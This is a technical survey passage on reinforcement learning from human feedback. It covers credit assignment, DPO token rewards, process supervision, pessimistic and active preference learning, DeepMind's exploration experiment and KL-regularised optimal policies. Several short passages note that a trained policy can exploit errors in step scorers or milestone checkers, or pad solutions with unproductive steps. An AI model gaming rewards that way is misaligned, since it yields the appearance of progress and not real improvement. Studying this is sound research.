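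Getting information from the last token back to the first is difficult. Developers can train each prediction to match the next one, but then the information moves back only one token at a time. They can also train every prediction to match the final score, which is right on average but noisy, because the score depends on everything that came later. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, mixes the two by giving a surprise $k$ tokens later a weight of $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise at the end of a 100-token answer has a weight of about 0.6% at the first token.

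In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) use this mixture to learn the value of each possible next token and derive the policy from those values. In tests on summarisation and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model, the method did about as well as PPO on the training objective, and an AI judge consistently preferred its answers. They also prove that its updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO, so the two probably don't assign credit very differently.

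A value network that predicts badly will credit the wrong tokens. VinePPO, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes, replaces the network with sampling. The policy completes an unfinished answer several times, and the average reward is the estimated value at that point. If 2 of 8 completions are correct, the value is 0.25, and an answer that turns out correct gets a credit of 0.75 from that point. VinePPO beat the PPO baselines in its study on two sets of mathematics problems. However, it needs several extra completions for every point it evaluates, and each one has to start from that point. Returning to an earlier point is easy with text but much harder when an agent has already acted, for example by sending an email.

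### The token rewards inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on comparisons of whole answers and uses no value network. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that it still produces a reward for each token. DPO's stand-in for the reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference policy's. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log splits into a sum with one term per token. For the best policy $\pi^*$, the term for token $a_t$ after text $s_t$ is

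$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The formula is potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. In the three-step example, suppose $V^*$ under (0, 0, 6) is 1 at the start, then 3, 5 and finally 0. The token terms are then 2, 2 and 1. Under (2, 2, 2), $V^*$ is 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives the same terms. DPO therefore doesn't reveal which of the two rewards people had in mind. Its token terms measure how much each token improves the answer's prospects, which is what training needs.

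Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. A trained model only approximates $\pi^*$, and how closely depends on the data. As a check, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The token rewards fell at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they inspected only a few examples by eye.

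In one experiment, searching for answers with a high total under the trained policy raised the win rate against reference summaries by 10–15% when the search kept five candidates at a time. Keeping more produced much longer and worse summaries, a sign of overoptimisation.

### Asking for judgements on segments

Another way is to ask people about parts of an episode. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips and used the comparisons to learn a reward for each moment. In the three-step example, a judge who sees only the first step should value it at 0 if the rewards are (0, 0, 6) and at 2 if they are (2, 2, 2), so the judgements can distinguish the two reward functions.

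This assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. But someone who watches a good opening move in chess may approve of it because it gives an advantage later, and adding up such judgements over a game counts that advantage many times. A short clip can also be impossible to judge, as may have happened with Qbert. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which finer-grained rewards produced better language models, but note that feedback on separate steps takes considerably more human effort.

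### Scoring each reasoning step

A mathematical solution divides naturally into steps. Process supervision uses labellers' judgements of each step, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of the two. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and usually stopped at the first error. The dataset of their labels has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

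The process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.3 give a score of 0.28. The outcome reward model learned from 100 solutions per problem, which a program had graded by their final answers. Each model then selected the best of many solutions to new problems.

The process model's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and it beat the outcome model however many solutions they chose from. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 candidate solutions each, the results were:

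| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. Their large process model labelled one set of solutions both by step and by outcome, and small models learned from the labels. Process supervision worked better at every amount of data, even when the outcome labels came from the large model, which can detect a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. In the same setting, choosing convincing wrong answers to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

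This is good evidence that step labels make better reward models for mathematics, but weaker evidence about RLHF as a whole, because the researchers didn't train a policy on either reward. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found similar error rates with both kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study had too few step labels to show a difference.

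Their first phase of labelling also showed that correct steps aren't always useful. Labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. A policy rewarded for every correct step could learn to do the same.

### Whether step labels are necessary

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome feedback contains nearly as much information as step feedback. They consider a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of episodes collected by a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, each with only its total reward. A learner picks, from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates that includes the true reward, the function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

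$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average total under the fitted reward, and $H$ is the number of steps. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant. The developer can therefore fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm that needs them, and the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the length of the episode.

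The coverage assumption is that $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a given state and how often $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ did, is not too large. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect later states, and $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ chose at random. A policy that always takes the first option takes each of its actions twice as often as $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}=2$. But its complete episode is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as common as it was under $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$. A simpler analysis would have put this episode-level ratio in the bound.

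The smaller ratio is enough because episodes share states. A fitted reward could overstate early steps and understate later ones by the same amount and still match the episode totals. But when many routes lead into a state, what happens afterwards doesn't depend on the route, so the early error can cancel the later one only if the early error is nearly the same for every route. Such an error acts like potential shaping and doesn't harm the choice of policy.

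Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons of whole episodes, but the bound has an extra factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. If totals range from 0 to 6, the factor is nearly a million, so the guarantee is only useful when total rewards have a narrow range.

The result is much less reassuring for language models, because the state is the whole text so far and two different texts never lead to the same state. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is then essentially the ratio for complete answers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem should be more useful for robots and games, where different sequences of actions can lead to the same state.

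The bound also leaves out computation. It concerns how many episodes provide enough information to find a good policy, not how long an algorithm takes to find one. Jia and colleagues suggest that if process supervision does better in practice, limitations of the algorithms are the likely reason. Lightman's results don't contradict the theorem, since they come from finite data on text. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the exact sum of the step rewards. A check of the final answer doesn't meet that condition if people care about the reasoning, because a solution with faulty reasoning gets full marks if its answer happens to be correct.

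The theorem also doesn't address exploration, because it covers only data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must collect their own data. They give a two-step problem whose reward depends on $d$ features. An agent that sees rewards at each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while an agent that sees only outcomes needs a number that grows exponentially in $d$.

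Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes or comparisons when some single data distribution would cover every policy reasonably well. It fits the reward and the value function together, which creates an optimisation problem that is hard to solve unless actions have deterministic results. Fitting the reward first and then exploring with it, which is closer to the usual order in RLHF, can trap the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the reward.

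### Step scores without labellers

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so developers often estimate step scores by sampling completions, much as VinePPO does. The choice between using the estimated success rate and using the change in it matters. Suppose an agent can take one of two routes. After route X, the sampling policy succeeds half the time, but a careful agent always succeeds. Route Y always leads to a partial success worth 0.8. The sampling policy takes each route half the time, so its average reward from the start is 0.65.

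| Best play on each route | True reward | Sum of the estimates | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

The sum of the estimates is higher for Y because it counts Y's good prospects at both steps. The sum of the changes equals the true reward minus 0.65 on either route, so it is higher for X. Jia and colleagues prove that the changes, known as advantages, lead to the best policy whichever policy is used for sampling. They also construct a case in which training on the estimates loses at least a third of the maximum reward. Rewarding changes also removes the incentive to pad a solution, since a correct step that makes no progress gets no reward.

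Learned step scorers, also called process reward models, still make mistakes. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, two standard datasets, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's errors without reasoning any better. Two responses to these problems avoid step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against a declared format, so it works only for properties that a program can check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution and predict whether the outcome is correct, and finds that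 this also improves the model's judgement of individual steps.

### Long agent tasks

A single click in a web task is seldom simply right or wrong, so AgentPRM (2025) scores each action by its chance of leading to eventual success and by the progress it makes. GiGPO finds states that several attempts at the same task have in common and compares the actions taken next. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) argues that such methods still give the same credit to every token within a step, whether it belongs to the agent's reasoning or to the action.

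Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of its attempts on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. They trained a smaller open model, Gemma3-12B, with extra rewards for reaching milestones, and its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of that rise can't be credited to the milestones alone, because the starting model also lacked the rest of the reinforcement learning. WebRL, the previous best open system, had reached 38.4% without milestones, so the improvement over it was 4.6 percentage points.

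Wang and colleagues present milestones as firmer evidence than a learned step scorer's output. But Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each milestone, so a policy could still learn to satisfy the checker without reaching the milestone. The extra rewards also don't meet the strict conditions for potential-based shaping. Wang and colleagues gave up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for rewards that are easier to learn from.

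## Learning a reward from few judgements

Feedback can also be scarce. A developer may have a few thousand comparisons for a model that can write an endless variety of answers, so most of the reward model's scores are for answers unlike any that people have judged. Training on a fixed dataset has to avoid relying on scores that the data barely support. If people can still compare answers, new comparisons help most for the answers with those poorly supported scores.

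### How one vote can mislead a well-fitted reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the reward model that best fits its data can still produce a bad policy, even with an enormous dataset. They study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. For a language model, the features could be the activations in its last hidden layer.

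The counterexample has one prompt and four possible answers, A, B, C and D, which differ in two features. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The dataset compares A with B many thousands of times and B with C once, but has no comparisons involving D.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
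| B | (1, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

B is one point worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model a judge picks B over C 27% of the time. If the judge picks B, the best-fitting model gives the first feature the largest positive weight allowed, because no other comparison in the data contradicts that choice. The policy then chooses A and gets one point less than it would with D. More comparisons of A and B don't help, since both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however many such comparisons people make.

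### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Their remedy is a pessimistic learner, which first computes which weights are plausible given the data. It then scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any plausible weights would give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, one comparison of B with C is compatible with almost any weight on the first feature, so A and B have very low scores. D, which no one has judged, differs from C only in the second feature, and the comparisons of A with B determine that feature's weight precisely. With enough data, the learner therefore chooses D.

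This works because the data cover D, meaning that they determine its reward relative to C. They don't need to cover A or B. Single-policy coverage means that the data contain enough information about one good policy, even if they contain little about the others. Without pessimism, the data would have to cover every policy that might look good by mistake. With several players, covering one policy is no longer enough.

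The error bound makes this precise. In the simplest case, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\big)\Big\| .$$

The left side is the true average reward that the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, and $c$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward gap. The last factor measures coverage, where $\bar\phi(\pi^*)$ is the average of the features of the best policy's answers and $v$ holds the features of some baseline answer, included because comparisons reveal only differences. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the dataset, where $z$ is the difference in features between the two answers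 in a comparison. The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and it is larger if the comparisons rarely varied the features that distinguish the best policy from the baseline.

With C as the baseline and 10,000 comparisons, the coverage factor is about 1 for D and about 100, the square root of 10,000, for A. If A had been the best answer, this factor would have grown as fast as the statistical error shrank, so more comparisons would not have improved the bound.

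The factor $1/c$ can also be large. It is 4 when all answers are about equally good, but about 405 when rewards can differ by 6 points. With a gap that large, judges nearly always agree, so their choices give little information about its exact size.

The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. If the data cover only poor policies, the bound guarantees little. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve this loss's dependence on coverage, $d$ and $n$ by more than a constant factor.

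These guarantees are much weaker for neural networks that learn their own features. When the reward isn't linear in its parameters, the bound on the error in those parameters includes a term that doesn't vanish as the data grow. Finding the worst case over all plausible networks may also be impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy acts as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near familiar answers.

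A reward can be learned from rankings of several answers in two ways. The first splits each ranking into separate comparisons, as InstructGPT's developers did. The second treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Both lead to good policies when combined with pessimism, but when there are many rankings, the second gives more precise estimates from the same data. The rankings have to be short because people find it hard to compare more than about seven items.

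### Choosing the next comparison

Active learning lets the program choose which comparisons people make. In the four-answer example, a few dozen more comparisons of B with C would have prevented the error. One rule that follows directly from the bound is to ask about the pair whose difference in features the data cover worst. Most recent methods use criteria of this kind from experimental design, the statistics of planning measurements. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair, and D-optimal design minimises the volume of uncertainty about the weights.

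Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria waste labels because they consider only how wide each confidence interval is. A reward gap that lies somewhere between 1 and 5 is very uncertain, but the first answer is clearly better. Their greedy algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels collected so far.
2. For every candidate pair, compute the estimated reward gap $\hat g$ and the half-width $D$ of its confidence interval.
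3. Compute the remaining uncertainty $D-|\hat g|$, which is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.
4. Ask a person about the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty.
5. Add the answer to the data and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose there are three candidates:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
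| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based on width picks pair 1, where the better answer is already known. Uncertainty sampling, an older rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, picks pair 3, although there is little left to learn about it. The greedy algorithm picks pair 2.

The greedy algorithm can need far fewer labels than a width-based rule, because the number of labels a pair needs grows as one over the square of its reward gap. For example, suppose $d$ pairs provide no information about one another, and all have a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap $\varepsilon$. A width-based rule queries all the pairs about equally often until it has resolved the hardest, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy algorithm drops the easy pairs early and needs only about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 200 labels instead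 of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm. They prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the minimum for any method, as long as no preference is too lopsided. The algorithm has to collect a second set of labels on all the pairs it has asked about, because the guarantee assumes that earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions.

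Both algorithms try to rank every pair of answers correctly, a debatable goal because it uses the most labels on answers that are nearly equally good. If two answers differ in reward by 0.01, choosing the worse one lowers the reward by only 0.01. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than find the best answer. They add that a model can identify the best of three answers and still rank the other two in the wrong order. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

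The greedy algorithm was tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using fixed features from a two-billion-parameter model and adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences better than five other selection methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The resulting reward models also tended to pick better answers out of eight candidates, as scored by two other reward models, but some of these differences were within the margin of error.

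### Generating many answers and labelling few

Developers often have to prepare all their comparisons before labelling begins. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the fact that generating an answer costs much less than having a person judge it. A developer can therefore generate many answers per prompt, instead of two, and send only the most informative pairs to labellers.

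Their measure of what is informative depends on the final policy. They prove that when direct preference optimisation trains on $n$ comparisons, the resulting policy's shortfall on the standard RLHF objective is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

once $n$ is large enough. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ again describes how well the comparisons determine each direction in the space of parameters, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse in the directions that comparisons can reveal. $I$ measures how much the policy's behaviour depends on each direction. They prove a matching lower bound, so the same quantity limits any method that uses those comparisons. The shortfall decreases as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, a faster rate that comes with the KL penalty.

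Suppose only two directions matter, and an error in the first adds nine times as much to the shortfall as an equal error in the second. If a fraction $p$ of the labels goes to the first, the trace is $9/p+1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of the labels on the first direction and a quarter on the second, which gives 16, so the shortfall is 20% smaller with the same number of labels.

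Both matrices depend on the best policy, which is not known in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead, and prove that the resulting choice of pairs is within a constant factor of the best one, where the constant depends on how far apart the two policies are. In simulations, choosing pairs this way did almost as well as choosing them with the true best policy. Comparing the reference policy's most frequent answers did poorly and barely improved with more labels.

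The language-model tests support the method less strongly. In one, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons, and the pairs the method selected gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy. In the other, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons from a pool of 160,800, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers more often when the method had chosen the comparisons. But the second test used at least half of a large pool, which is not a small number of judgements, and both tests compared the method only with an arbitrary choice of pairs, not with another active method.

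### Exploration during training

A fixed pool can't contain answers that the policy has yet to discover. Online RLHF collects new comparisons as the policy changes, but random sampling may not produce the answers most worth judging. If an unusual kind of answer loses its first few comparisons, the policy produces it less often, and people then have fewer chances to correct a mistaken judgement.

An exploration bonus counteracts this by favouring answers on which there is little data. It is the reverse of pessimism, in which the learner subtracts its uncertainty from the estimated reward because an overrated answer can ruin the policy when the data are fixed. When people can judge the answer, a comparison or two corrects the overrating, so the learner adds its uncertainty instead.

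In the version that Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose, the bonus for comparing answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$b_t(x,y,y')=w_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi},\qquad V_t=\lambda \mathbf{1}+\sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top .$$

Here $\psi$ is the difference between the two answers' features, $\psi_s$ is the same difference for an earlier comparison $s$, and $\mathbf 1$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible, and $w_t$ scales the bonus. With $\lambda=1$, a difference of length 1 that people have never seen gets a bonus of $w_t$. If they have judged 99 pairs with exactly that difference, the bonus falls to $w_t/10$.

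In each round, the current policy and a slightly older copy each write an answer, and a judge compares them. The program updates $V_t$ and then trains the policy with direct preference optimisation plus a term that contains the bonus. To save computation, the practical version applies this term only to comparisons already in the dataset. It adds the bonus inside a logistic function, whose slope determines how strongly training raises the answer's probability. If earlier training has lowered an answer's implied reward to −3, a bonus of 2 makes this upward push about four times as strong, but the same bonus weakens the push for an answer that training hasn't lowered. In this version, the bonus therefore mostly helps answers that lost early comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that the practical version consistently beat several strong baselines.

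### Google DeepMind's efficient exploration experiment

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), which reported that fewer than 20,000 comparisons could match standard offline training on 200,000. Earlier work on active exploration had reported savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

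They started with Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, after it had learned from human-written examples but before any RLHF. The training prompts were 200,000 requests for writing, coding, mathematics, summaries and other tasks. A separate 1,000 prompts served for the final evaluation, which measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. They compared four algorithms:

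| Algorithm | Which answers the judge compares | When the models are updated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | After all the comparisons are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the most recently trained model | Every 25,600 comparisons, starting again from the original model |
| Online RLHF | Two at random out of 16 from the current model | Every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed exploration | The two out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | Every 64 comparisons |

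All four used a reward model. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from comparisons, as direct preference optimisation does, but could not make this competitive with their online algorithm.

For each pair of answers, the reward model predicts the probability $p$ that the first would beat the second. Training raises or lowers the policy's probability of producing the first answer in proportion to $p-\tfrac12$, then does the same with the answers reversed. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which is a moving average of the policy's own recent versions and so changes during training.

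Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal, making it $p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. If $p$ is 0.7, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge. With a nudge of, say, 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training rewards the better answer more than it penalises the worse one. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse gave worse results. The paper does not explain why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability moves that probability to other answers, which may be worse, whereas raising a good answer's probability has a more predictable effect.

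The fourth algorithm also requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Its reward model has one main output and 100 variants, which together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each variant adds the outputs of two small networks to the main output, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the comparisons. The variants learn to make the same prediction for a comparison when the data include many similar ones, but the random networks keep their predictions apart when there are few.

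For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The program computes the predicted probability $p$ for every pair under each of the 100 variants, and sends the judge the pair for which $p$ varies most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

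This rule treats close calls differently from Zhao and Jun's. If all 100 variants predict a 50–50 split, their predictions don't vary, so the program selects a different question. Zhao and Jun's greedy algorithm would keep collecting judgements until it could identify the slightly better answer. For training a policy, selecting a different question seems better, since little depends on which answer is better.

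The tenfold saving comes from several changes, including comparing the current model's answers instead of the starting model's and adding the nudge, which lets online training continue without collapsing. The best test of active querying is therefore the comparison with online RLHF, which also has the nudge but picks its pairs at random. Information-directed exploration did better, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring large gains. They don't report how many labels active querying saves on its own. They also say their description isn't detailed enough for others to reproduce the results.

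The experiment used a reward model instead of human judges. This model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, and the preferred one was then drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The learner's assumption about how judgements arise was therefore exactly right, and the judgements had none of the errors people make when tired or rushed. The same reward model also scored the final models, so the win rates measure how well each algorithm learned to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. If the reward model had a systematic flaw, a more efficient algorithm would probably learn to exploit it with fewer labels too.

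The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates $w$ of information-directed exploration and offline RLHF after $n$ comparisons, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each. They then extended both curves. The result says that offline RLHF would need a billion labels to match what the new algorithm achieves with a million, and a billion is 5,000 times the largest number they tested.

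The 1,000-fold saving is a forecast, and it is sensitive to the exponents $b$. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the new algorithm's exponent must be about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. If either levels off sooner, the forecast could be far too high or too low. The tenfold saving was measured, but with only one model and one simulated judge.

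### Real annotators and AI labels

Researchers still disagree about whether active querying saves much labelling when people do the judging. Of the 2026 language-model experiments described here, two replayed labels from an existing dataset and DeepMind's used a simulated judge. None collected new human labels for the pairs that an algorithm chose. In earlier work on robotics and games, Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons on which several reward models disagreed, and found that on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

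People may also find the selected comparisons harder. As Xing showed, you can't tell from choices alone whether two answers are close or judges overlooked the difference, so an algorithm that selects close calls may collect many labels that mostly reflect inattention. Harder comparisons also take longer. If the selected pairs took people three times as long to judge, collecting a tenth as many labels would reduce the total time only to about a third. Waiting for labels can cause further delays. DeepMind's algorithm updated its models after every 64 choices, which is easy with a simulated judge but means a long wait if labellers return their work in weekly batches.

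Needing fewer labels saves much less money when an AI supplies them. If a human comparison costs \$5 and an AI comparison costs one cent, avoiding 180,000 comparisons saves \$900,000 with human labels but only \$1,800 with AI labels. Generating 16 answers per prompt instead of two could cost more than that \$1,800. DeepMind's experiment was itself training on AI feedback, since a model supplied every label. If a developer has an AI judge good enough to supply every label, the judge's accuracy matters much more than the number of labels.

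Human judgements would then be most valuable for answers that the AI judge gets wrong. Methods based on disagreement between reward models are poorly suited to finding these. If all the models learn from the same AI judge, they will come to agree on its consistent mistakes, and the program will stop selecting those answers for human review. Asghari and colleagues propose instead that an AI system explain why one answer is better and a person check the explanation, but they haven't tested this.

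## What the reference policy does in the training objective

The standard RLHF objective takes the reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The learned policy therefore depends on the reward, the penalty's weight $\beta$, and how likely each answer was before training. For any given reward, an exact formula describes how these factors combine.

### The best policy for a given reward

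For a single prompt, left out of the notation here, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

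Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

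| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00000003 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.9998 |

With $\beta=1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to 1.75, and dividing by 1.75 gives the column in the table. The best policy doesn't always choose C, although C has the highest reward. A policy that always chose C would get a reward of 2, but C would be 20 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the penalty of $\log 20$, about 3, would bring the total to about −1. The total is 0.35 for the reference policy and 0.56 for $\pi^*$.

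Comparing two answers removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If two answers have the same reward, training should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy makes the worse answer more likely, the better one needs a large enough lead in reward to overtake it. The reference policy gives A 14 times as often as C, so C overtakes A only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta\log 14$, or $2.64\beta$. C's reward is 2 higher than A's, which is too little at $\beta=1$ but enough at $\beta=0.5$.

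If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero, however high the answer's reward. Exact zeros are rare in language models, but multiplying an extremely small probability usually leaves it small. If an answer starts at one in a billion and its reward is 2 points above the worst answer's, training with $\beta=0.5$ can raise its probability to at most one in 18 million. In practice the probability may not rise at all, because a policy learns from the answers it samples and may never sample this one.

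### The reference policy as a prior

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises to give a posterior probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as an actual Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior.

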